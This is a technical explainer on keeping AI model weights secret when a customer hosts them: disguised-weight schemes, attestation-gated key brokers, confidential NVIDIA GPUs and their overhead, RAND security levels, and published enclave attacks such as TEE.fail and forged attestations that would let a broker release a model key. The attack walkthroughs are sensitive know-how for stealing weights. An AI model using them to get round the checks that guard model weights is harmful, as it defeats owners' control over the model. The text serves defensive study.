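The model is split so that it can use the GPU, but the GPU is active less than 1% of the time. The new defence with mixed columns took 903 milliseconds, about as long as ArrowCloak. At ArrowCloak's speed, all 12 blocks would take about 11 seconds.

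These times probably exaggerate the problem, because the enclave's software was written in Python and exchanged data with the GPU through network sockets. Saini and colleagues wrote faster C++ code for TransLinkGuard, but even with it the protected model generated tokens about 13 times more slowly than the unprotected one. TZ-LLM slowed generation by less than 5% on its own test board. The hardware is too different for an exact comparison, but splitting a model looks like a poor choice wherever the device can protect the whole model.

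### Amulet

Mao and colleagues designed Amulet to avoid the constant exchanges. It uses fully random masks, arranged so that the enclave doesn't have to remove one after every multiplication.

Before the model runs, the enclave multiplies each weight matrix by random matrices on both sides, so that $W$ becomes $Q_1^{-1}WQ_2$. The input to the layer arrives already multiplied by $Q_1$. The accelerator then computes

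$$XQ_1 \cdot Q_1^{-1}WQ_2 = XWQ_2$$

The two masks in the middle cancel. The result is still masked by $Q_2$, but the next layer's weights begin with $Q_2^{-1}$, which cancels it. The whole calculation can therefore stay on the accelerator. The enclave takes part only twice, to mask the input and to unmask the answer, however many layers the model has. It also subtracts new random numbers from each input to stop an attacker from learning about the masks by choosing revealing inputs.

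The operations between the multiplications take little compute, but they make this harder. One common operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −1, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. If a mask has already added the two numbers together, ReLU returns 2 for their sum, and nobody can recover the right answer from that. Amulet avoids this problem by converting the random mask into a shuffle before such operations, because shuffling doesn't change the result ReLU gives for each number. It hides the shuffled numbers among additional random ones, then converts the shuffle back into a random mask after the operation. The accelerator does this work too.

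On models from the image classifier ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave, and about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier scheme that Mao and colleagues compared it with. Accuracy barely changed. ArrowMatch, which matches columns one by one against a public model, shouldn't work on Amulet because each disguised column combines all the original columns.

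Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. ArrowCloak's mathematical argument is a reason to have this proof checked independently, and Zhou and colleagues did not include Amulet in their tests of Collapse. The steps around ReLU and similar operations seem the most promising place for an attacker to start, since the numbers the accelerator handles there are shuffled rather than thoroughly mixed.

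Even if the proof holds, it covers only weight theft. Mao and colleagues don't aim to prevent imitation, though Amulet can give an imitator less to learn from by returning only the final answer, such as a diagnosis without the model's confidence in it.

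## Server enclaves that release the model key only after a check

Disguised weights are a workaround for accelerators that an attacker can read. NVIDIA's recent server GPUs can prevent the machine's administrators from reading the model, so a server can run the whole model in protected hardware with undisguised weights. To deliver the weights without giving the customer the key, the owner usually sends them encrypted and has a key broker release the key only to a machine that has proved what software it is running.

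Suppose a hospital wants to run a 140 GB language model on its own eight-GPU server because its patient records can't leave the building. The hospital's administrators control the server, the network and the power supply. The model's owner wants it to answer the hospital's questions for years without any administrator being able to copy it.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The owner encrypts the weights with a random content key, as with the X-ray modules, and then encrypts the content key with a second key that stays in the broker. The hospital can keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted content key on an ordinary disk, since neither can be decrypted without the broker. The broker has little data to process, because a content key is typically 32 bytes long and the 140 GB of weights never pass through the broker.

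The owner also gives the broker a list of the measurements it will accept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline what happens when the hospital switches the server on, and Pogorelec gives further details from a recent standard:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that the owner has approved, and the hardware computes a measurement of the software. The image contains a loader, which can fetch, decrypt and run a model, but no secrets.
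2. The loader asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once. It also generates a new pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The processor signs a statement that ties together the measurement, the challenge and the public transport key. The GPUs provide signed evidence about themselves for the same launch.
4. The broker checks that the certificates lead back to the chip makers and are still valid, that the signatures match, that the challenge is the one it has just issued, and that the measurement is on the owner's list.
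5. If everything is in order, the broker decrypts the content key, encrypts it again with the public transport key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the content key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs.

All these messages travel over the hospital's network, where an administrator can record or block them. Recording the broker's reply doesn't help the administrator, because the private transport key exists only during that run of the virtual machine. After a restart, the loader has to generate new transport keys and ask the broker again. The check normally happens only at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers, as NVIDIA points out.

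The hospital has its own reason to check the attestation, since it doesn't want the loader to send patient records to the model's owner. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental system in which both sides verify the enclave.

### When one measured byte differs

A small change to a file produces a completely different hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit.

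Suppose an administrator changes one character in the loader's settings, from 0 to 1, so that the loader saves a copy of its memory to disk if it crashes. The virtual machine starts normally, and the processor signs an accurate statement about it. But the measurement isn't on the owner's list, so the broker doesn't send the key and the hospital can't read the 140 GB of data.

The administrator might try to get around the check, but each of the obvious attempts fails.

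| What the administrator tries | Why the broker refuses |
|---|---|
| Editing the statement to show the approved measurement | The processor's signature no longer matches |
| Sending a genuine statement recorded last week | It contains an old challenge |
| Substituting the public key of a laptop | The processor signed a different public key |
| Using a GPU that has no protection | The GPU can't supply valid evidence |

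The broker also withholds the key after harmless changes. If the hospital installs a security update in the virtual machine, the model won't start until the owner has examined the update and added the new measurement to the list.

The owner also has to take old measurements off the list. Suppose an approved loader turns out to have a flaw that lets an administrator run code inside the enclave. The hospital can start that version again, and its attestation will still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. It resembles reinstalling an old X-ray module, but the owner can prevent it by changing the broker's list, without a counter in every machine.

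Removing a measurement takes effect only at the next key request. A virtual machine that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory and can keep using them until it stops. An owner who wants to cut off a customer sooner has to build a regular check-in into the loader.

### Where the key broker runs

The easiest option is to use the hosting cloud provider's key service as the broker, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this can fail. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's policy to give themselves access, and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. The cloud provider could do the same, since it runs the key service.

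An owner can instead run the broker on its own machine, but it then has to build a secure key store and write software that checks attestations correctly. Mistakes are easy to make in both. The hospital's server also needs a network connection to the owner.

The broker can also run inside an enclave, so that the key never exists outside protected hardware. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, and a broker that keeps its key only in memory loses it when the power fails.

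An air-gapped server can't contact a broker at the model owner's office, so it needs one on site, where the customer controls the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software rules can't protect a key on a machine that someone else controls. The on-site broker therefore needs its own enclave, and the security of the whole arrangement depends on hardware in the customer's building.

For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the broker offline and connecting it only when a server needs the key. This could suit the hospital, whose server might restart only a few times a year. Any other request would stand out in the broker's log.

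### How the protection reaches the GPU

The processor's encrypted memory doesn't protect weights that have moved to the GPU. In NVIDIA's design, the GPU is a second enclave with its own signing key, and the two enclaves share an encrypted connection.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how data crosses this connection. The virtual machine encrypts the weights before putting them in a buffer in ordinary memory, so an administrator who reads the buffer sees only encrypted data. The GPU then fetches the weights over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its GPUs, and decrypts them. The processor's commands to the GPU are also encrypted in transit. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts this traffic too.

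Engineers normally use a profiler to see how long each GPU operation takes, but the profiler turns off GPU tracing because it could expose protected memory. The GPU also restricts its precise timers, since timing can reveal secrets. Engineers therefore have to tune the system using its overall speed and what they can see on the CPU.

Accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, but tested only speed. Red Hat describes a region of GPU memory that holds decrypted data behind hardware firewalls, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe the data there as unencrypted. The firewalls can stop an administrator who works through software, but they may not stop someone who can open the GPU package and probe the memory itself.

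A GPU without these features can still be part of an enclave if the processor or the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, gives the enclave sole access to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement "is not airtight".

| | GPU with its own protection | Ordinary GPU attached to a CPU enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Data travelling between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Readable |
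| Evidence of the GPU's condition | The GPU signs its own report | The GPU can't sign one |
| What keeps other software out | The GPU's firewalls and encryption | Access rules in the processor or hypervisor |
| Debugging tools on the GPU | The GPU disables them | The owner has to arrange for this separately |

An ordinary GPU is a poor choice for the hospital, because technicians there can attach a probe to the PCIe connection. It might be acceptable in the owner's own data centre, where guards keep people away from the wiring.

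Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a third design, in which the GPU is the only enclave. The key goes straight to the GPU, and the processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read. The owner would then have to trust less hardware and software. NVIDIA's current design still requires an enclave on the processor.

### Why the code needs an audit

An attestation shows that the approved program is running, but that program may leak the weights. Suppose the owner approves a loader without noticing that its crash reports, which are written to the hospital's disk, include part of its memory. The measurement is correct, so the broker releases the key. An administrator who can make the loader crash then gets a readable piece of the model, and may be able to collect the rest by repeating the crash.

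An administrator can also look for flaws from outside, because everything the loader receives passes through the hospital's machine. When the loader looks up a network address, for example, the administrator can return a malformed reply designed to take control of the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many other possible weak points, including the Linux kernel and PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks. They recommend starting with an empty image and adding only what the loader needs. NVIDIA's reference design for customer-run servers also uses a stripped-down operating system, but NVIDIA states that it doesn't protect against flaws in the application.

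The server runs a compiled program that may not match the source code, so reading the source isn't enough. The owner could compile a loader that lets it read patient records, and the hospital could compile one that lets it copy the weights, so neither can be sure that the other's build matches the source.

A reproducible build solves this problem. The owner and the hospital each compile the same source code and check that the results are identical. Every stage has to be reproducible, from the program to the final enclave image, and a single differing timestamp in a file is enough to make the results differ. If the build isn't reproducible, they can use tools that compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on a build that a third party has checked.

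The owner must also protect the computers used to write and build the loader. If an attacker adds malicious code before the owner records the measurement, the altered loader becomes the approved version and the broker will release the key to it.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing model keys. A model's developer signs the conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves it meets them. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing confidential AI does the reverse.

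OPAQUE published a preview of the specification, a Python toolkit for developers and a suite of 91 tests. The public demonstration shows the order of the steps but doesn't use an enclave. The broker and the protected program run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key.

The 91 tests have a similar limitation. They check the protocol's logic against synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. Passing them all shows that the code follows the rules as written, but a developer needs a separate test on the hospital's server to find out whether the broker can correctly read evidence from that server's processor and GPUs.

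OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence than the demonstration, but the company reporting them also wrote the standard. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The identical output helps an auditor confirm that the toolkit matches its source code, but it doesn't show whether the hardware is secure.

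Checks under the standard can't detect an attestation forged with a genuine signing key extracted from a chip, because its signature is valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

### What the protection costs

In a paper dated June 2026, Asad and Grunseid ran models on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, with protection on and then off, keeping everything else the same. They work for Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but probably not of the industry. The table gives the overhead of protection for the main workloads. The training figures are for an in-house model, and the others are for models from the Qwen and MiniMax families.

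| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched software, 256-token answers | Too small to measure |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% fewer |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% fewer |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, patched software, 256-token answers | 14.4% fewer |
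| Training a model with 41 billion parameters on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time |
| The same training with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The calculations on the GPU hardly slow down. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, starting with the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes 15.7 microseconds to submit with protection, compared with 3.45 without it. In one test with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the processor sent about 185 commands each time the model produced the next token for eight users. Protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of commands once and submitting it as a single job.

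The 34–39% loss has a different main cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In protected mode, the software has to wait for each copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. The researchers moved the copying to a separate thread, which almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU. This fix wasn't yet standard in the main serving programs when they ran their tests. An owner who wants it has to audit the changed software and approve a new measurement.

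Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also takes time, and software can't remove that delay. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. With MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, the slowdown fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 7.0% for 1,024. In another test, with 256-token answers and the model on four GPUs, the slowdown rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The hospital might well be at the high end of these ranges if its doctors mostly ask for short answers about long records.

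The loss also depends on how the GPUs divide the work. Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, lost only 1.9% with the longest prompts because the researchers had divided the work so that the GPUs exchanged less data.

Individual results are less precise than they look. The researchers measured MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs in two series, with the same prompt length, answer length and number of users, and found a performance loss of 4.8% in one and 1.1% in the other. They repeated the test five times in each of two sessions, which gave more reliable figures of 2.8% and 3.6%. Their summary gives a performance loss of 10–13% for training, but this leaves out the 24% they measured with 8-bit numbers.

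NVIDIA claims that protected models run at "up to 98%" of normal speed. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on the newer B300 with patched software, using two prompt lengths and seven levels of demand. The loss of speed ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% across the 14 results and averaged 3.9%, so about 96% would be a fairer summary. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long, so the tests don't cover short answers, where Asad and Grunseid's server slowed the most. For longer answers, the two sets of results agree fairly well.

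Loading a model slows down much more than running it. In one test, the speed of copying from the processor to a GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. At that rate, a single GPU would need 40 seconds instead of about 3 to receive the 140 GB model, but the model is loaded only at startup. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation or the start of the virtual machine.

A model too large for one server could be a bigger problem. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 2 TB, but the eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory between them, so the model needs a second server or fewer bits per parameter. Protected mode blocks the fast direct connection between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to go through the CPUs instead. Nobody measured the resulting slowdown in these tests.

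### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the world's most capable states treat as top priorities.

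RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, where each layer should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 it judged level 5 unachievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres.

Level 4 calls for confidential computing, and level 5 includes everything in level 4. RAND asks for three assurances:

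- The enclave protects the weights against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and is stored only there.
- The enclave runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and that code outputs nothing except the model's answers.

The hospital's server could meet the third condition if the owner audits the loader well, but it would probably fail the other two. RAND wrote in 2024 that GPU enclaves had no protection against physical attacks. A broker at the owner's office keeps a key outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively requires the broker to run inside the enclave. Taken strictly, that condition would prevent even the owner from reading its own weights.

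Confidential computing is also only one part of level 4. RAND calls for guards at every entrance, a ban on phones and laptops near the servers, and hardware that limits how much data can leave. It suggests capping total yearly output at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. For the 140 GB model, this would be 7 GB a year, or an average of about 55 tokens per second for the whole hospital. In the Blackwell tests, a single user of MiniMax-M2.7 received more than 170 tokens per second. The cap is more practical for the terabyte-sized models that RAND had in mind.

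RAND designed these levels for laboratories that guard their own buildings. A customer could agree by contract to post guards and search visitors, but the model's owner would have to rely on the customer to protect the model from the customer's own staff.

The interviewed experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. It is clearly better than giving the hospital readable weights, but using a confidential virtual machine and a protected GPU is not enough for an owner to claim level 4.

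Enclaves also do little to protect the know-how behind a model. The owner can encrypt a model's architecture along with its weights, but the engineers who designed it still know how it works. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods and design knowledge, which someone can pass on in a short conversation.

### Which closed models customers can host

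Google is the clearest example of a laboratory that lets customers host a closed model on this kind of hardware. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for customers who run the connected version of Google's product on their own Blackwell servers. Google already offered Gemini to air-gapped customers on hardware it supplies.

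When Google supplies the hardware, it has some control over what is inside the machine before it arrives. Customers who use their own servers could have altered them beforehand, so Google has to rely more on attestation for those machines.

Sambi's announcement doesn't describe how Google protects the weights. The evidence that Gemini's deployment involves confidential computing comes mainly from the hardware suppliers. In Google Cloud's original 2025 announcement, an NVIDIA executive named confidential computing as part of the platform. NVIDIA's announcement, which promised protection for model owners as well as customers, quoted a Google vice president who welcomed the feature. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* also lists it among the features of the servers Dell sells for Gemini. These statements make it likely that Google uses the hardware to protect its weights, but they don't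 establish where the key broker runs or which software Google has approved.

*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a press report, gives more detail about one version, a Gemini appliance that works without an outside connection. A reseller says that if someone violates the machine's protection, it records a marker and shuts down, which removes the model from memory. The customer then has to return it to the reseller, Dell or Google. The appliance also has to reconnect briefly through a private channel to receive a new version of Gemini. These are a seller's claims about its own product. According to the article, even someone with physical possession of the machine can't get at the model, a stronger claim than RAND's 2024 assessment of GPU enclaves would support.

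Other work is at an earlier stage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list running models on customers' premises as one use of their design, but they don't announce such a service for Claude in their paper. The system Red Hat is developing with the open-source project Tinfoil isn't a supported product.

Cohere's Model Vault uses similar hardware, but to protect customers' data from Cohere. Cohere serves each customer from a separate copy of the model in a confidential virtual machine with protected NVIDIA GPUs, and the customer receives only answers. Kerner reports that every answer comes with an attestation, which lets customers check the hardware, software and security policies that protect their data. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that outside auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export the data. The hospital could use such a service without revealing its records to Cohere,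 but the records would have to leave the building.

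## How enclaves have been broken

The key broker in the hospital example assumes that nobody outside the enclave can read its memory and that only genuine hardware can sign an attestation. In 2025, two groups of university researchers showed that neither assumption is safe once an attacker can open the server, using equipment that cost $1,000 or less. In 2026, two other researchers found a way to forge attestations for an older AMD processor without opening the case.

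### Why encrypted memory leaks

A server's processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules, so someone who taps the wires between them sees only encrypted values. But current Intel and AMD servers use deterministic encryption. As Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*, the encrypted value depends only on the key, the data and the data's physical address. If the processor writes the same number to the same address twice, the encrypted value is therefore the same both times, although it would be different at another address.

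Suppose a program stores a digit from 0 to 3 at one address. The observer first makes a table by watching the program handle known digits.

| Digit stored | Encrypted value on the wires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9c41 |
| 1 | 27e8 |
| 2 | b05d |
| 3 | 61fa |

The program then stores a secret key one digit at a time at the same address. The observer sees 27e8, 61fa, 61fa and 9c41, looks them up, and gets 1, 3, 3 and 0. Each digit holds two bits, so the observer has learned eight bits of the secret without knowing the encryption key. After 128 digits, the observer would have a whole 256-bit key. If the processor mixed a fresh number into the encryption at every write, the two 3s would look different and the table would be useless.

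Real memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, which have too many possible values to list in a table. The attack therefore needs a place where the program chooses among only a few values, and code that makes digital signatures often has one. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes signing code that splits the private key into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a small table of precomputed numbers. The researchers learned each piece of the key by matching the encrypted entry to the table. A single signing operation was enough to reveal an Intel attestation key.

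Weights are much harder to recover with this method. At 16 bits each, eight of them share a block, and the attacker usually has no short list of candidates for the eight together. An attacker who wants the model would do better to steal a key and use it to obtain the weights.

### Three attacks on the memory wires

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the wires between a processor and its memory and recorded which addresses the processor used, because the addresses travelled unencrypted (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). This exposed a program's pattern of memory accesses but not the data itself. Such equipment was estimated at the time to cost about $170,000, which may have persuaded people that only well-funded laboratories posed a serious threat. Chuang and colleagues consider that figure a vast overestimate, and built their own equipment from second-hand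 parts for under $1,000.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the server. WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, which is newer |
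| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Lets the attacker read encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Lets the attacker read encrypted traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Intel keys that can sign attestations | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel keys that can sign attestations; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

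The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves.

Battering RAM's interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address without guessing values. BadRAM (2024), an earlier attack by the same team, did this by making a memory module report twice its real size. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. The newer interposer passes the start-up checks because it begins redirecting addresses only afterward, according to its designers' website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). This kind of access could expose decrypted weights directly, but the attack wouldn't work on the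 hospital's Blackwell server if that server uses DDR5.

TEE.fail matters more to model owners because it works on DDR5 and breaks TDX, which many confidential virtual machines use. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a description of the attack taking three minutes, while the forum post puts it at about 15 minutes. In either case, an attacker could finish during a maintenance visit.

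The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, to make the secret pass through the one memory channel that the interposer reads. The hospital's administrators have that control as part of their job, but a cleaner or a burglar would find it hard to get.

### What one stolen key unlocks

Reading one machine's memory gives an attacker whatever that machine happens to be processing. An attestation key can be worth far more.

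On an Intel server, every attestation depends on a key that Intel has certified for that server's processor. An enclave supplied by Intel uses this key to approve a second key, which signs the attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted the first key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then approve their own signing keys and sign any statement, on any computer. According to the forum post, they signed a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at Intel's highest trust level.

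Suppose a hospital administrator buys a second-hand server and does the same. The administrator then uses an ordinary computer with no enclave to ask the broker for the key to the 140 GB model. The broker sends a new challenge, and the computer returns it with the approved measurement and the public half of a transport key the administrator has just created, all signed with the stolen credentials. This answer passes all the broker's checks on the processor, so the broker encrypts the content key for the administrator's computer, and the administrator decrypts the weights.

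The broker also checks evidence from the GPU, but that evidence can come from a GPU in another computer. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let a web interface for a language model pass NVIDIA's attestation while running with no enclave protection. They did not steal a proprietary model, but they defeated the type of check the broker relies on.

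WireTap came closer to a real theft of a shared secret. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data private. The network then sent them the secret seed that its members share. The equivalent failure here would be for the broker to send the content key to the administrator's computer.

A forged attestation has a valid signature, so the broker logs an ordinary successful request. The stolen key keeps working until Intel revokes it or the broker starts refusing that processor. An attacker can use it against any model owner whose broker accepts it.

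Protecting attestation keys better would not be enough to solve the problem. In another test, Chuang and colleagues did not extract Intel's keys. They extracted a private key belonging to Secret Network's own program and used it to obtain the network's master key. The loader on the hospital's server has a similar private key, its transport key. An administrator who recorded the broker's reply and extracted the transport key could decrypt the content key without forging anything.

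### The root secret in AMD's Milan processors

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reached a similar result with software alone on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a server's administrators normally have.

Their attack defeats a safeguard against old firmware. Each processor contains a root seed, a secret number set permanently in the chip. The processor hashes this seed repeatedly to produce the signing key for each firmware version, with fewer rounds for newer versions. In simplified form, version 10 of the firmware gets the seed after 245 rounds, and version 11 gets it after 244. Version 11 can calculate version 10's secret by hashing once more. But an attacker who breaks into version 10 can't calculate version 11's secret, and so can't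 sign as version 11, because nobody can reverse a hash.

Someone who has the root seed can calculate the key for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The seed is supposed to stay inside the chip's permanent start-up program, which passes only a hash of it to later software.

Shen and Qin installed an old version of the firmware and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. This let them run their own code on the secure processor, the small separate processor that signs attestations. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the part of the chip that holds the seed, but had not properly blocked writing to it. They developed two independent ways to recover the seed. With it, they could forge a report showing the latest firmware, even though the attack requires old firmware.

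In 2021, other researchers found a way to extract these seeds by disturbing the processor's power supply, which normally requires opening the server. The new attack can run through the server's remote management controller. AMD asked Shen and Qin to keep the first half of the attack confidential until 12 May 2026, and issued a security notice about it. For the second half, AMD relayed an internal expert's view that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

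That answer is unconvincing for a model owner. The owner would normally deal with the 2021 flaw by requiring newer firmware, but a forged report gets past that requirement. It would be safer for the broker to refuse all Milan processors, the only generation for which Shen and Qin claim the result.

### Software attacks that leave the key alone

The host can also attack without forging anything. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs for it to run. Shen and Qin summarise BadAML, a 2025 attack that hides malicious code in these tables. The start-up measurement doesn't cover the tables, so the attestation looks normal. On the hospital's server, the broker would release the content key to the approved loader, and the administrator's code would then run in the same virtual machine as the decrypted weights.

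An owner can take steps against this attack. According to the forum post, Intel's TDX measures the tables if whoever sets up the machine configures it correctly. The owner would then have to check that measurement too and know what it should be.

Researchers have also used flaws in AMD's processors to roll back part of a virtual machine's state and to load altered microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. AMD has corrected many of these flaws with updates that raise the version number in the attestation. A broker can require the new number, but then the hospital can't start its model until it has installed the update.

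### The GPU's dependence on the processor

An attacker who wants the weights from a protected GPU may not need to attack the GPU if they can break into the confidential virtual machine on the main processor. This virtual machine holds the model before it reaches the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so if an attacker breaks in, the GPU's protection no longer helps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a review of the protection on NVIDIA's H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, stresses how much that protection depends on the virtual machine.

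Gu and colleagues also state that code and data must be in readable form in the GPU's own memory while the GPU uses them, which suggests that this memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the GPU's package and probes the memory inside, and the review describes such an attack as difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. The memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, so an interposer like the ones used on server memory would have nowhere to fit.

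The connection between the main processor and the GPU is a more accessible target. To keep existing programs working, NVIDIA added protection to several data routes, each with its own format and transfer method, and any of them could contain a mistake. The researchers tested whether data stayed protected on these routes and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues had to infer much of NVIDIA's design because most of the software is closed. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different components as performing attestation. The researchers point out that this doesn't affect security, since both components are inside the trusted part of the GPU, but an owner who has to rely on the system might reasonably want a clearer account. Their tests covered one H100 at a time, so they don't show how well eight linked Blackwell GPUs protect a model.

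### HyperTheft and what followed

On older AMD servers, the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's encrypted memory through software, so the host doesn't need an interposer. The hypervisor can't decrypt what it reads, but it can detect when the value at an address changes and when an earlier value returns. Over time, these patterns can reveal some of the data.

In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights through leaks of this kind, according to a timeline published by Unmitigated Risk. Weights can therefore be stolen even if nobody can decrypt them. In 2025, CipherSteal used the same type of leak to steal the inputs to a protected neural network, so users' data was at risk too.

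AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) consider the software route closed on current processors, but still open on older ones and wherever the feature is off. The model owner should require ciphertext hiding to be switched on.

An interposer gets around ciphertext hiding by tapping the wires outside the processor, where the feature has no effect. Chuang and colleagues used one on an AMD Zen 5 server, a generation that supports ciphertext hiding, and extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL's signing code is written to take the same time whatever the key is, which prevents timing attacks but didn't prevent this one.

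These were signing keys, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could copy a large model the same way. On a GPU server, the weights pass through the CPU's memory mainly while the model is loading, so an observer would probably have much less data to capture than if the model ran on the CPU.

Gu and colleagues note that, before this generation of hardware, researchers had also shown they could reconstruct neural networks by intercepting data on unencrypted memory and GPU connections. Encrypting both connections has made that harder.

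### Who has to deal with physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work, but they deny that the attacks break any promise they made. Intel points to a 2021 document in which it said its server memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the later attack. AMD also treats such attacks as out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

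Asad and colleagues defend this boundary. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they explain the argument more clearly than the chip makers do. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the cloud company as operator of the software, but it relies on the same company to guard the building. In their view, the recent attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model, because they show what happens when someone has it.

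The distinction between software access and physical access makes sense for a large cloud provider. Thousands of employees and any number of intruders might reach its management software, but far fewer people can open a server, and they are on camera when they do. At the hospital, the administrators who run the software can also open the servers, so distrusting them with the software while trusting them to guard the hardware achieves very little.

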